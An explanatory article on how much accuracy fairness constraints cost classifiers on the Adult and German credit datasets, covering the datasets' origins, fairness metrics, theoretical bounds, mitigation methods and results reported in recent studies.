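# The accuracy cost of fairness constraints on the Adult and German credit datasets, and the limits of both as fairness benchmarks

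## What are the two datasets, and what is meant by the accuracy cost of fairness?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of two labels, such as "good credit risk" or "bad credit risk". Classifiers that learn from past records often give the favourable label to one group of people more often than to another. A fairness constraint limits this difference. A constrained classifier usually labels somewhat fewer people correctly than an unconstrained one, and this loss is called the accuracy cost of fairness.

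To measure how much accuracy is lost under fairness constraints, researchers need records of real people that include a known outcome and each person's sex, race or age. Much of this data has come from two public datasets, Adult and German credit. Adult is based on a 1994 US survey, and German credit on loans a bank made from 1973 to 1975.

### Adult

Each row of Adult describes a person who answered the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey by the US Census Bureau. Barry Becker extracted the records, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. According to the repository's page for the dataset, *Adult* (1996), Becker kept people over 16 who worked at least some hours each week and had an income above $100. That left 48,842 rows, each with 14 facts about the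 person and one label.

The first row of the Adult dataset, in the copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a 39-year-old white man with a bachelor's degree. He has never married, comes from the United States, and does clerical work for a state government 40 hours a week. He had a capital gain of $2,174 and no capital loss. His label is "<=50K", meaning he earned no more than $50,000 a year. The task is to predict that label from the other columns. The positive label is an income above $50,000, which was high for 1994. Most of the columns are easy to understand, except for a survey weight called fnlwgt, which fairness researchers commonly drop.

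A protected attribute is a personal characteristic by which researchers group people when they measure fairness. In Adult, they commonly use sex, race and age. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. For Adult as a whole, it is 23.93%. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, report a base rate 19.45 percentage points higher for men than for women, which implies about 30.4% for men (roughly 9,900 of 32,650) and 10.9% for women (roughly 1,770 of 16,192).

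Other papers give slightly different figures, mostly because 3,620 rows have missing entries and many researchers delete them. Of the remaining 45,222 rows, 24.78% are positive. For this version, *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) gives base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%.

### German credit

German credit is far smaller, with 1,000 rows and 20 columns. Each row is a loan from a regional bank in southern Germany, and the columns describe the borrower and the loan. Hans Hofmann donated it to the same collection in 1994. The positive label, "good", means that the borrower paid every instalment on time. *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a paper from the algorithmic fairness conference FAccT, shows the first few rows. The first borrower, a 67-year-old man who owns his home, borrowed 1,169 marks over six months to buy a radio or television and was labelled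 a good risk. The second, a 22-year-old woman, borrowed 5,951 marks over 48 months for the same purpose and was labelled a bad risk.

The German credit dataset contains 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), the bank had already judged all these borrowers creditworthy, and whoever drew the sample deliberately included extra bad loans, so the 30% share of bad loans is not the default rate among the bank's customers. The protected attributes are age and sex, although a coding error means the file does not actually identify sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the share of bad loans in each group, from which the base rates follow.

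| Dataset | Group | Rows | Base rate (share positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Everyone | 48,842 | 23.9% |
| Adult | Men | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Adult | Women | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| German credit | Everyone | 1,000 | 70.0% |
| German credit | Men, as coded | 690 | 72.3% |
| German credit | Women, as coded | 310 | 64.8% |
| German credit | Over 25 | 810 | 72.8% |
| German credit | 25 or younger | 190 | 57.9% |

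The groups in German credit can be very small. The 190 younger borrowers include only 80 with a bad loan.

### How they became standard

Both datasets were donated without fairness in mind, and they were ordinary test data for learning algorithms until fairness researchers needed data with protected attributes. Pedreschi and colleagues used German credit in 2008, in one of the field's first papers. Calders and colleagues used Adult in 2009. Theirs is the earliest fairness paper known to Ding, Hardt and colleagues to use it, who traced the dataset's history in *Retiring Adult* in 2021. Adult was then made popular by a much-cited 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues on recoding data so that a classifier trained on it treats groups alike. The widely used fairness software packages AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn include Adult as a standard example. Ding and colleagues found more than 300 fairness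 papers that had used it by 2021.

Fabris and colleagues think the habit of using these datasets reinforced itself, because once influential papers had made them famous, researchers had a clear incentive to try new methods on them. Using a familiar dataset also has a legitimate benefit, since readers can see that the author has not made up data to suit the method.

Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, about one in five. COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, appeared in 81, and German credit in 35. More than 100 other datasets appeared only once.

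*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) gives a more recent count, based on a search last updated in September 2025. Of the 95 studies selected, 48 used Adult, 37 used German credit and 30 used COMPAS. These figures are not evidence that use has risen, because the search covered a different literature, fairness in software engineering, and the studies go back to about 2017. Together, the two counts indicate that both datasets have been heavily used in more than one research community.

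### Accuracy, and what it should be compared with

A classifier can do well on the rows it learned from by memorising them, so researchers fit it on one part of the data and test it on the rest. This division is called a train-test split. Accuracy here is the share of people in the test part whom the classifier labels correctly. Adult comes already split into 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. German credit comes as a single file, so each team has to make its own split.

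Accuracy figures are hard to judge without a baseline. The natural baseline is the constant predictor, which gives everyone the more common label. On Adult, it predicts that nobody is a high earner and is right for 76.07% of people. On German credit, it predicts that every loan is good and is right for 70%. Ding and colleagues report 85% accuracy on Adult for logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, which is about nine points above the constant predictor.

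The constant predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, so it has no gap between groups on any of the measures below. Removing these gaps therefore never requires losing more accuracy than a classifier's margin over the constant predictor. That margin is about nine points for logistic regression on Adult, and would be only five points for a classifier with 75% accuracy on German credit.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, which goes against the German credit dataset's own documentation. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes a cost matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to classifying a bad customer as good and 1 to classifying a good customer as bad. Approving all 1,000 borrowers is more accurate than refusing them all, but under this matrix it would cost the bank 1,500 instead of 700. A drop in accuracy on German credit therefore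 doesn't measure the lender's loss.

### Three ways to measure a gap

For a group g, write:

- PR(g) for the share of the group whom the classifier predicts positive;
- TPR(g), the true positive rate, for the same share among those whose true label is positive;
- FPR(g), the false positive rate, for the same share among those whose true label is negative.

For two groups a and b, the definitions are then:

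- Demographic parity gap = |PR(a) − PR(b)|
- Equal opportunity gap = |TPR(a) − TPR(b)|
- Equalized odds holds when TPR(a) = TPR(b) and FPR(a) = FPR(b)

Le Quy and colleagues call demographic parity "statistical parity". Kamiran and Calders call the gap "discrimination" and keep its sign, so a negative value means the difference has reversed.

Here is an invented example with 40 people.

| Group | People | Truly positive | Truly positive and predicted positive | Truly negative and predicted positive |
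|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The classifier predicts that 11 of the 20 people in group A are positive (55%) and 6 of the 20 in group B (30%), so the demographic parity gap is 25 percentage points. It correctly identifies 8 of the 10 truly positive people in group A (80%) and 3 of the 5 in group B (60%), so the equal opportunity gap is 20 points. The false positive rate is 3 of 10 (30%) in group A and 3 of 15 (20%) in group B, a gap of 10 points. The classifier violates equalized odds because both its true positive rate and its false positive rate differ between the groups. It classifies 15 of the 20 people in each group correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.

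There is no agreed way to turn a failure of equalized odds into one number. Le Quy and colleagues add the two differences, which gives 30 points here. The "average odds difference", common in software engineering, averages them, which gives 15 points here because both differences have the same sign. Readers comparing two papers have to check which version each used. The field hasn't settled on one fairness measure either. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found the average odds difference and its relatives in 26 studies, demographic parity in 25 and equal opportunity in 24.

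The choice between these criteria depends partly on how far one trusts the labels. Demographic parity ignores the true labels. A bank could satisfy it by lending to the safest borrowers in one group and to an equal share of the other group picked at random, which seems unfair. Equal opportunity and equalized odds rule that out, but they treat the labels as correct. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau whose records count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. If companies favoured white men, the labels reflect that preference, and a classifier could have equal true positive rates across groups while repeating it.

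The same doubt applies to accuracy. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels. They insist on it anyway, because any alternative would mean guessing which labels are wrong. Most work on these two datasets also assumes that accuracy on the given labels is worth preserving, usually without saying so.

### The accuracy cost and the curve behind it

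The accuracy cost of a constraint is the test accuracy of the unconstrained classifier minus that of the constrained one, at a stated size of the remaining gap. This difference in accuracy means very little unless the size of the gap is reported with it.

Suppose a researcher lowers the score threshold for group B to narrow the demographic parity gap in the invented example. As the threshold falls, the people in group B with the next-highest scores get the positive label one at a time. Suppose that only the third of the next five is truly positive.

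| Extra people in group B predicted positive | Remaining demographic parity gap | Accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 points | 75.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20 points | 72.5% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 15 points | 70.0% | 5 points |
| 3 | 10 points | 72.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 5 points | 70.0% | 5 points |
| 5 | 0 points | 67.5% | 7.5 points |

If a paper reports only that a method lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, readers can't tell whether it closed a fifth of the gap or three-fifths of it. If one method lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and leaves a gap of 20 points, while another lowers it by 5 and leaves a gap of 5, neither is simply better, since the first may lose less accuracy only because it closes less of the gap.

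Some comparisons are clear, though. Adding two people is worse than adding three on both counts, since it leaves a larger gap and a lower accuracy. In the terms of Kamiran and Calders, one classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate and has no more discrimination. Throw out everything that some other classifier beats in this way, and what remains traces the fairness-accuracy curve, which gives the best accuracy reached at each permitted size of the gap:

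Best accuracy at ε = the highest accuracy of any available classifier whose gap is at most ε

In the example, with only group B's bar free to move, the curve is at 75% when the researcher permits a gap of 25 points, 72.5% at 20, 15 or 10 points, 70% at 5 and 67.5% at zero. The accuracy cost at any permitted gap is the drop from 75%. Even at zero, accuracy is higher than the constant predictor's, which would be right for 25 of the 40 people, or 62.5%. The word "available" matters in the definition because a better learning algorithm, or the freedom to move group A's bar as well, could raise the whole curve. The best possible curve may therefore lie above a published one, which shows only what somebody achieved.

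It also matters which gap the researcher closed. Giving the positive label to five more people in group B closes the demographic parity gap. It also happens to close the equal opportunity gap, because the classifier now finds 4 of the 5 truly positive people there, or 80%, as in group A. But it also gives the positive label to 7 of the 15 truly negative people in group B, a false positive rate of 47%, compared with 30% in group A. Group B's rate is now about 17 points higher than group A's, whereas with the original classifier it was 10 points lower. By equalized odds, the classifier still treats the groups differently, even though the researcher has lost 7.5 points of accuracy.

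## Why would a fairness constraint lower accuracy, and how is one imposed?

The classifier in the invented example misclassified about a quarter of the people even without the constraint. Its accuracy loss of 7.5 points therefore reflects both the constraint and the classifier's own mistakes. To separate the two, it helps to start with a classifier that makes no mistakes, then consider what changes when its predictions are uncertain.

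### The cost for a perfect predictor

A perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity with no loss of accuracy. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both criteria partly for this reason. It argues that equalized odds is easier to satisfy with a more accurate predictor, so the criterion rewards collecting better data.

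A perfect predictor can, however, violate demographic parity, because it gives each group the positive label at that group's base rate. Its demographic parity gap therefore equals the difference in base rates. In Adult, the base rates are 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, so closing the gap of about 19.5 points means giving some people the wrong label.

The smallest number of wrong labels follows from a simple fact about counting. If 11% of a group are high earners and a classifier labels 30% of the group as high earners, then at least 19% of the group must have the wrong label. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate b and the share s that the classifier labels positive, as Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove. Demographic parity forces s to be the same for both groups. Writing w for a group's share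 of the population:

Overall error ≥ w(women) × |s − b(women)| + w(men) × |s − b(men)|

Suppose s starts at the women's base rate and rises towards the men's. Each step adds errors among women and removes errors among men. Men make up two-thirds of Adult, so each step removes more errors than it adds, and the best choice is to go all the way to the men's base rate. The men's term is then zero, which leaves:

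Smallest possible error under demographic parity = smaller group's population share × difference in base rates

For Adult, this is 0.332 × 19.45, or about 6.4 points. Counting people gives the same answer. The classifier labels every man correctly and gives the positive label to 30.4% of the 16,192 women, or about 4,920. About 1,770 women earn over $50,000, so about 3,150 women get the wrong label, which is 6.4% of the 48,842 people. Lowering the men's rate to the women's would instead mislabel about 6,350 men, or 13% of everyone. The version of Adult without missing entries also gives 6.4 points, because women are 32.7% of its people and the difference in rates is 19.7 points.

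| Dataset and protected attribute | Smaller group | Its population share | Difference in base rates | Cost of demographic parity for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Women | 33.2% | 19.5 points | 6.4 points |
| German credit, sex as coded | Women | 31.0% | 7.5 points | 2.3 points |
| German credit, age | 25 or younger | 19.0% | 14.9 points | 2.8 points |

If the constraint permits a gap, the women's rate only has to come within that distance of the men's. With a permitted gap of 10 points on Adult, the accuracy loss falls to 0.332 × 9.45, or 3.1 points. The fairness-accuracy curve of a perfect predictor is therefore a straight line, and on Adult each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by about a third of a point.

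Zhao and Gordon state their main theorem in a slightly different form, adding the two groups' error rates without weighting them by size. Under demographic parity, this sum is at least the difference in base rates, so on Adult at least one sex must have an error rate of about 10% or more. The bound shows how badly a classifier may treat one group, but it only weakly limits overall accuracy when one group is small.

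Both results are lower bounds on a classifier's total error, not on the accuracy it loses to the constraint. Real classifiers on Adult already have error rates far above 6.4%. Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained neural network, for example, misclassified 15.7% of people. Such a classifier could in principle satisfy demographic parity without making any more errors. Whether it has to lose accuracy depends on how confident its predictions are for the people whose labels would change.

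### Why some decisions are cheap to change

Most classifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1 and then give the positive label to everyone above a threshold. Suppose for now that the score p is the true probability that a person with those recorded facts has a positive label. Predicting "positive" is right with probability p, and predicting "negative" is right with probability 1 − p. The most accurate rule is to predict "positive" whenever p is above one half. Reversing that decision lowers the chance of being right by the difference between the two probabilities:

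Expected accuracy lost by reversing one decision = |2p − 1|

For someone with p = 0.55, the loss is 0.1, so reversing ten such decisions adds one error on average. For someone with p = 0.95, the loss is 0.9, and ten reversals add nine errors on average. A perfect predictor assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1, so every reversal adds one error, while an uncertain classifier can reverse some decisions with a smaller expected loss.

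Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, use this to find the most accurate classifier at any permitted gap. They write the error as a sum over people, in which each positive decision contributes 1 − 2p. The demographic parity gap is also a sum over people, because each positive decision raises the positive rate of that person's group by one divided by the group's size. The problem is then to find the reversals that reduce the gap most for the least loss of accuracy.

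Here is an invented population of 200 men and 100 women.

| Probability of a positive label | Men | Women | Unconstrained decision | Accuracy lost per reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 | Positive | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | Positive | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 | Negative | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 15 | Negative | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 60 | Negative | 0.8 |

The unconstrained classifier gives the positive label to 60 men (30%) and 15 women (15%), a gap of 15 percentage points. On average, it classifies 255 of the 300 people correctly (85%).

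The change that loses the least accuracy is to give the positive label to the ten women at 0.4. Each reversal lowers the expected number of correct labels by 0.2 and narrows the gap by one point, since there are 100 women. Together, the ten reversals lower the expected number of correct labels by two and reduce the gap to 5 points.

Reversing the decision on a man at 0.6 also loses 0.2 of a correct label, but there are twice as many men, so it narrows the gap by only half a point. That is a loss of 0.4 per point, compared with 0.6 for the next women in line, at 0.2, so it is better to take the positive label away from the ten men at 0.6. This loses two more correct labels, and both groups now have a rate of 25%. The classifier is right about 251 people on average, or 83.7%, so demographic parity has lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. In the same population, it would lower a perfect predictor's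 accuracy by 3.5 points.

The first ten points of the gap cost as much accuracy as the last five. Zeng and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. On the best possible curve, each further cut in the gap costs at least as much accuracy as the one before. (The earlier example with 40 people didn't follow this pattern because it counted the actual labels of a few individuals instead of averaging over many.)

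The best rule for demographic parity has one threshold for each group. If men have the higher rate to begin with, the thresholds are:

- Men: 1/2 + t / (2 × men's population share)
- Women: 1/2 − t / (2 × women's population share)

The number t is zero without a constraint and grows as the permitted gap shrinks. On Adult, the women's threshold moves about twice as far as the men's, because each decision about a woman changes her group's rate about twice as much. For instance, if the men's threshold rises to 0.55, the women's falls to about 0.40.

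This rule requires knowing each person's sex when making the decision, which law or policy may forbid. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule that doesn't use sex. It adjusts the threshold according to how likely a person is to belong to each group, given their other recorded attributes. It can't be more accurate than the best rule that is allowed to use sex, since that rule is chosen from a set that also includes every rule that doesn't. On Adult the difference may be small, because the family relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which indicate sex.

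Under equal opportunity, reversing a decision lowers accuracy by the same amount but changes the gap differently. Accepting someone raises the group's true positive rate only if that person is truly positive, so accepting people with higher probabilities closes more of the gap on average. In the invented population, the ten women at 0.4 include an average of four who are truly positive. Accepting all ten raises the women's true positive rate from 48% to 64%, compared with 72% for men. As a classifier becomes more certain, the accuracy lost to equal opportunity and equalized odds shrinks towards zero, while the accuracy lost to demographic parity approaches the loss for a perfect predictor, which is above zero whenever base rates differ.

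The |2p − 1| rule assumes that p is known and that both kinds of error matter equally. A trained model only estimates p, and its estimates may be wrong, so reversing a decision near the threshold sometimes corrects a mistake. The measured loss of accuracy can therefore be smaller than the rule predicts, or even negative. The cost matrix that comes with German credit also treats the two errors unequally, assigning a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. With these costs, the bank should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 5/6. Lending to a borrower with p = 0.5 instead of refusing would not change expected accuracy, but it would raise the expected cost by 2 units.

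### The most that a constraint can cost

Closing a gap completely never has to lower accuracy by more than the difference in accuracy between the unconstrained classifier and the constant predictor. That difference is about nine percentage points on Adult and about five on German credit.

A similar limit applies to the accuracy lost under a partial constraint. Suppose a lender flips a coin for each applicant, using the unconstrained classifier on heads and the constant predictor on tails. On average, this halves the demographic parity gap and the classifier's accuracy margin over the constant predictor. The unconstrained network that Zhao and Gordon trained on Adult had a gap of 18.9 points, so halving it to about 9.5 points should lower accuracy by at most about 4.5 points. Choosing the reversals carefully, as in the example above, should reduce accuracy much less.

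These limits apply to the best available classifier, and a poorly designed or tuned method can lose more accuracy. A loss of more than nine points on Adult is probably due to the method, since predicting that nobody earns over $50,000 would have been more accurate.

There is one case in which the whole margin is lost. A group's rate of positive predictions depends on its base rate b as follows:

PR(g) = FPR(g) + b(g) × (TPR(g) − FPR(g))

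Under equalized odds, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, so the remaining demographic parity gap is (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. On Adult, where the base rates differ by 19.5 points, a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5% would still have a gap of 0.55 × 19.5, or about 10.7 points. Removing this gap while keeping equalized odds requires TPR = FPR. The classifier then labels high earners and others positive at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about income, and its accuracy can at best match that of the constant predictor.

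*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this conflict from predictions to the data a classifier uses. When base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same true label, also removes everything useful for prediction. A researcher who wants a small gap on both measures can satisfy each only approximately.

### Changing the data before training

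*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) sorts methods for imposing a constraint by whether they act before, during or after training. The simplest methods that act before training give some rows more weight or change how often they appear. A more ambitious approach replaces each person's recorded facts with a new description that hides the protected attribute.

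Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced an influential version of this approach and tested it on both Adult and German credit. Their method describes each person by similarity to a small set of prototypes, which are artificial people placed among the real ones. Someone close to a prototype belongs to it with high probability, and someone far away with low probability. For person n and prototype k, with d as the distance between them:

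M(n, k) = exp(−d(n, k)) / (sum of exp(−d(n, j)) over all prototypes j)

Each prototype also has a number between 0 and 1, which serves as its prediction. A person's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's probabilities of belonging to each prototype. The method chooses the positions of the prototypes and their predictions to minimise a loss with three parts:

Loss = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

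- L_z measures unfairness. For each prototype, it takes the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to it, and it adds up these differences.
- L_x measures how much of the original data the new description loses, by trying to rebuild each person's facts from the prototypes.
- L_y measures how badly the scores predict the true labels.

Suppose there are two prototypes, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2. If men and women both belong to the first with an average probability of 40%, then both groups have an average score of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, even though individual scores differ. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal rates of positive labels if a lender then gives that label to everyone above a threshold.

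Varying the weight A_z traces the curve. At zero, the method applies no fairness constraint, and larger values close more of the gap but usually reduce accuracy. Zemel and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 but did not publish the whole curve. For each method, they reported at most two points: the version with the least discrimination and the version with the largest difference between accuracy and discrimination.

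The basic version of the method measures distance the same way for everybody, so it doesn't need the protected attribute at decision time. The full version does need it, because Zemel and colleagues let each column's weight in the distance depend on the person's group, reasoning that the same fact may mean different things in different groups. On Adult, the column whose weight differed most between men and women was whether a person had never married.

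They changed the data instead of the classifier so that an impartial body could prepare the new descriptions and give only these to companies, which could then train whatever classifiers they liked. On Adult, the new descriptions hid sex well. For every prototype, men's and women's average probabilities of belonging to it differed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

### Changing the training itself

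Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put the constraint into the training. Their algorithm, exponentiated gradient, repeatedly trains an ordinary classifier on reweighted data and adjusts the weights until the constraint holds. Its objective is:

Minimise error(Q), subject to violation_k(Q) ≤ ε for every constraint k

Q stands for a mixture of classifiers. For demographic parity, each group has two constraints, one upper and one lower, which keep its rate of positive predictions within ε of the overall rate. The gap between two groups can still exceed ε. On Adult, women's rate differs from the overall rate by only about two-thirds of the gap between women and men, because women are part of the overall rate. With ε set to 1 point, the demographic parity gap can therefore be as large as about 1.5 points.

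The algorithm turns the constraints into penalties. It gives each constraint a penalty rate λ_k, which can't be negative, and combines everything into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + sum over k of λ_k × (violation_k(Q) − ε)

Boubekraoui and colleagues describe what follows as a game between a learner, who chooses classifiers to make L small, and an auditor, who chooses penalty rates to make L large. If the learner breaks a constraint, the auditor can raise L by increasing the penalty on it, up to a fixed total. The game proceeds as follows:

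1. The auditor starts with equal penalty rates on all constraints.
2. The learner trains the classifier that minimises L at the current rates.
3. The auditor measures how far this classifier violates each constraint. The penalty rates on violated constraints rise, and the rates on constraints with room to spare fall. The adjustment is exponential, which gives the algorithm its name.
4. The learner and auditor repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping a running average of their choices. They stop when neither could improve L by more than a small amount by departing from the average.

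Step 2 works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. Suppose the current classifier on Adult favours men, and the auditor has set a net penalty of 0.05 on men's rate being too high and another of 0.05 on women's being too low. Dividing each penalty by the group's share of the population adds 0.075 to the loss from a positive prediction for a man and subtracts 0.15 from the loss for a woman. This is equivalent to training on weighted rows, in which a woman who earns over $50,000 has a weight of 1.15 and any other woman 0.85, while a man who earns over $50,000 has a weight of 0.93 and any other man 1.07. If the classifier takes sex as an input and estimates probabilities well, the men's threshold moves to about 0.54 and the women's to about 0.42. The women's threshold moves twice as far, as in the formula from Zeng and colleagues.

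The result is a randomized classifier. To label a person, it draws one of the trained classifiers at random and uses that one's prediction. If 60 of 100 equally likely classifiers would give someone the positive label, that person has a 60% chance of getting it. The mixture can reach combinations of accuracy and fairness that no single classifier in it reaches, but two identical applicants may get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler alternative for people who find this unacceptable. It trains a classifier at each of many fixed penalty rates and lets the user choose one of those classifiers.

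Agarwal and colleagues traced the curve of accuracy against fairness by running the algorithm with permitted violations ε from 0.001 to 0.1. The algorithm needs the protected attribute during training, to measure violations, but not when making decisions, unless the researcher also includes it as an input.

### Changing the thresholds afterwards

Postprocessing leaves the trained score unchanged and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equal opportunity and equalized odds. The method needs only a set of people with known scores, groups and true labels, not the original training data or any knowledge of how the model works.

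Equal opportunity is the simpler case. Lowering a group's threshold raises its true positive rate, so for any target rate, each group has a threshold that reaches it. The researcher tries different targets and keeps the pair of thresholds that produces the fewest errors.

Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates have to match too, and each group has only one threshold to adjust. If the model predicts better for one group than for the other, there may be no useful pair of thresholds at which both rates agree. Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomness. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in group A, but only 60% and 15% in group B. The researcher can bring group A to group B's rates by keeping each positive prediction in group A with a probability of 82.5% and changing each negative prediction to positive with a probability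 of 7.5%:

- True positive rate: 0.70 × 0.825 + 0.30 × 0.075 = 60%
- False positive rate: 0.10 × 0.825 + 0.90 × 0.075 = 15%

If the researcher has access to the scores, they can do better by randomizing decisions only for people who score between two thresholds. Either way, the group with the least accurate predictions limits how well the final classifier can do. In this example, group A gets less accurate predictions and group B gains nothing. Hardt and colleagues think this gives the decision-maker a useful incentive to improve predictions for group B. Critics can reasonably answer that the constraint only makes predictions worse until someone improves them.

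The original method required exact equality, which gives one point instead of a curve of accuracy against fairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, added a setting r, the largest permitted difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. For each r, solving a linear programme (an optimisation problem that software solves quickly) gives the combination of thresholds with the fewest errors. Increasing r from zero traces the curve until the constraint no longer has any effect. Allowing a small difference can also remove the need for randomness, as it did in one of their examples with r at 5 percentage points. They also found that, on datasets larger than Adult, postprocessing an accurate model matched or beat the other methods they tried.

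Postprocessing always needs the protected attribute at decision time, because the attribute determines which threshold applies. It can't be used where the decision-maker doesn't have that information or isn't allowed to use it. It also complicates comparisons, because a method that uses a person's sex has an advantage over one that doesn't. When Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on Adult, they included sex among the columns for every method.

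## How much accuracy do fairness constraints cost on Adult?

Three papers from 2026 report measurements on Adult. Boubekraoui and colleagues ran exponentiated gradient with logistic regression as the base model. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight methods of reducing gaps and averaged each method's results over four kinds of model. d'Alosio and Moussa, in *FairRF*, searched for settings of a random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) that combine high accuracy with a small demographic parity gap.

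Their main results for demographic parity are below. Gaps and costs are in percentage points, and a negative cost means that accuracy rose.

| Study | Protected attribute | Model and method | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy cost | Demographic parity gap before and after | Splits | Error estimate for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boubekraoui and colleagues | Sex | Logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | 83.6% → 81.7% | 1.9 | 18.5 → 1.8 | 10 | ±0.4, ±0.6 |
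| Li and colleagues | Sex | Average of four models, adversarial debiasing | 84.9% → 84.1% | 0.8 | 18.1 → 4.8 | 3 | None |
| Li and colleagues | Sex | Average of four models, reject option | 84.9% → 77.6% | 7.3 | 18.1 → 3.6 | 3 | None |
| Li and colleagues | Race | Average of four models, adversarial debiasing | 84.9% → 84.8% | 0.1 | 9.8 → 2.1 | 3 | None |
| d'Alosio and Moussa | Sex | Random forest, FairRF | 84.1% → 85.6% | −1.5 | 19.1 → 16.4 | 20 | ±0.2, ±0.4 |
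| d'Alosio and Moussa | Race | Random forest, FairRF | 84.1% → 85.5% | −1.4 | 10.2 → 7.3 | 20 | ±0.2, ±0.3 |

### Demographic parity

The first row is the most informative because Boubekraoui and colleagues constrained one ordinary model, closed nine-tenths of the gap between men and women, and reported how much the results varied. Closing the gap that far lowered accuracy by 1.9 points in ten-fold cross-validation on 30,940 records.

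A perfect predictor would lose about 5.9 points of accuracy at the same remaining gap. Logistic regression loses less because its predictions for many people are uncertain, and reversing those lowers accuracy only slightly. It also loses far less than the roughly 7.1 points that would be lost by closing nine-tenths of the gap through randomly swapping in the constant predictor's predictions, which are right for 75.7% of people in this version of the data.

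However, the constraint widened another gap. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy for men and women, separately among high earners and everyone else. The larger of the two differences rose from 14.0 to 26.9 percentage points. Some effect of this kind is unavoidable, because no informative classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ.

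Adversarial debiasing, one of Li and colleagues' eight methods, also reduced the demographic parity gap, by 13.3 points, but increased the equal opportunity gap from 9.6 to 21.8. The method trains a predictor together with a second model that infers each person's sex from the predictions, and it penalises the predictor when the second model is right. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but this figure is a little uncertain. Adversarial debiasing trains its own predictor, while the "before" figure averages logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network, so part of the difference may come from the change of model.

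Five milder methods in the same comparison closed between 0.5 and 7.9 points of the gap between the sexes, and none lost more than 0.5 points of accuracy. MAAT, which closed 7.9 points, averages the predictions of a model trained for accuracy and a model trained for fairness. It lost about 0.06 points of accuracy per point of gap closed, compared with 0.11 for exponentiated gradient, which closed much more of the gap. This fits the rule Zeng and colleagues proved for the best possible curve, that closing the last part of a gap loses the most accuracy per point, but two methods on different models are weak evidence for it.

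Reject option classification is the outlier. It reverses decisions close to the threshold in favour of the group with fewer positive predictions. Reversing those decisions should reduce accuracy the least, yet the method lost 7.3 points, almost as much as the 7.8 that random replacement would have lost.

Much of the accuracy lost with the reject option probably comes from labelling far more people as high earners, which demographic parity does not require. Li and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of high earners and the share of everyone else that the models classify correctly. Both shares can be calculated from that average, the accuracy and the base rate. Without any fairness method, the models found about 61% of high earners and wrongly labelled about 7% of everyone else as high earners. With the reject option, these figures were about 79% and 23%, and the share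 of all people labelled as high earners rose from about 20% to 37%.

The reject option raised the average of the two shares from 76.8% to 78.1%, even though it greatly reduced accuracy. A paper that reported only this average would have shown an improvement.

Averages over methods are just as sensitive to these choices. Across all eight methods, mean accuracy on Adult with sex as the protected attribute fell by 1.5 points, but leaving out the reject option would reduce the drop to 0.7 points. The mean demographic parity gap fell from 18.1 to 10.8 points, while the mean equal opportunity gap hardly changed, from 9.6 to 9.3, because three of the eight methods made it larger. Whether these methods appear to work reasonably well on average or do almost nothing therefore depends on which gap is measured.

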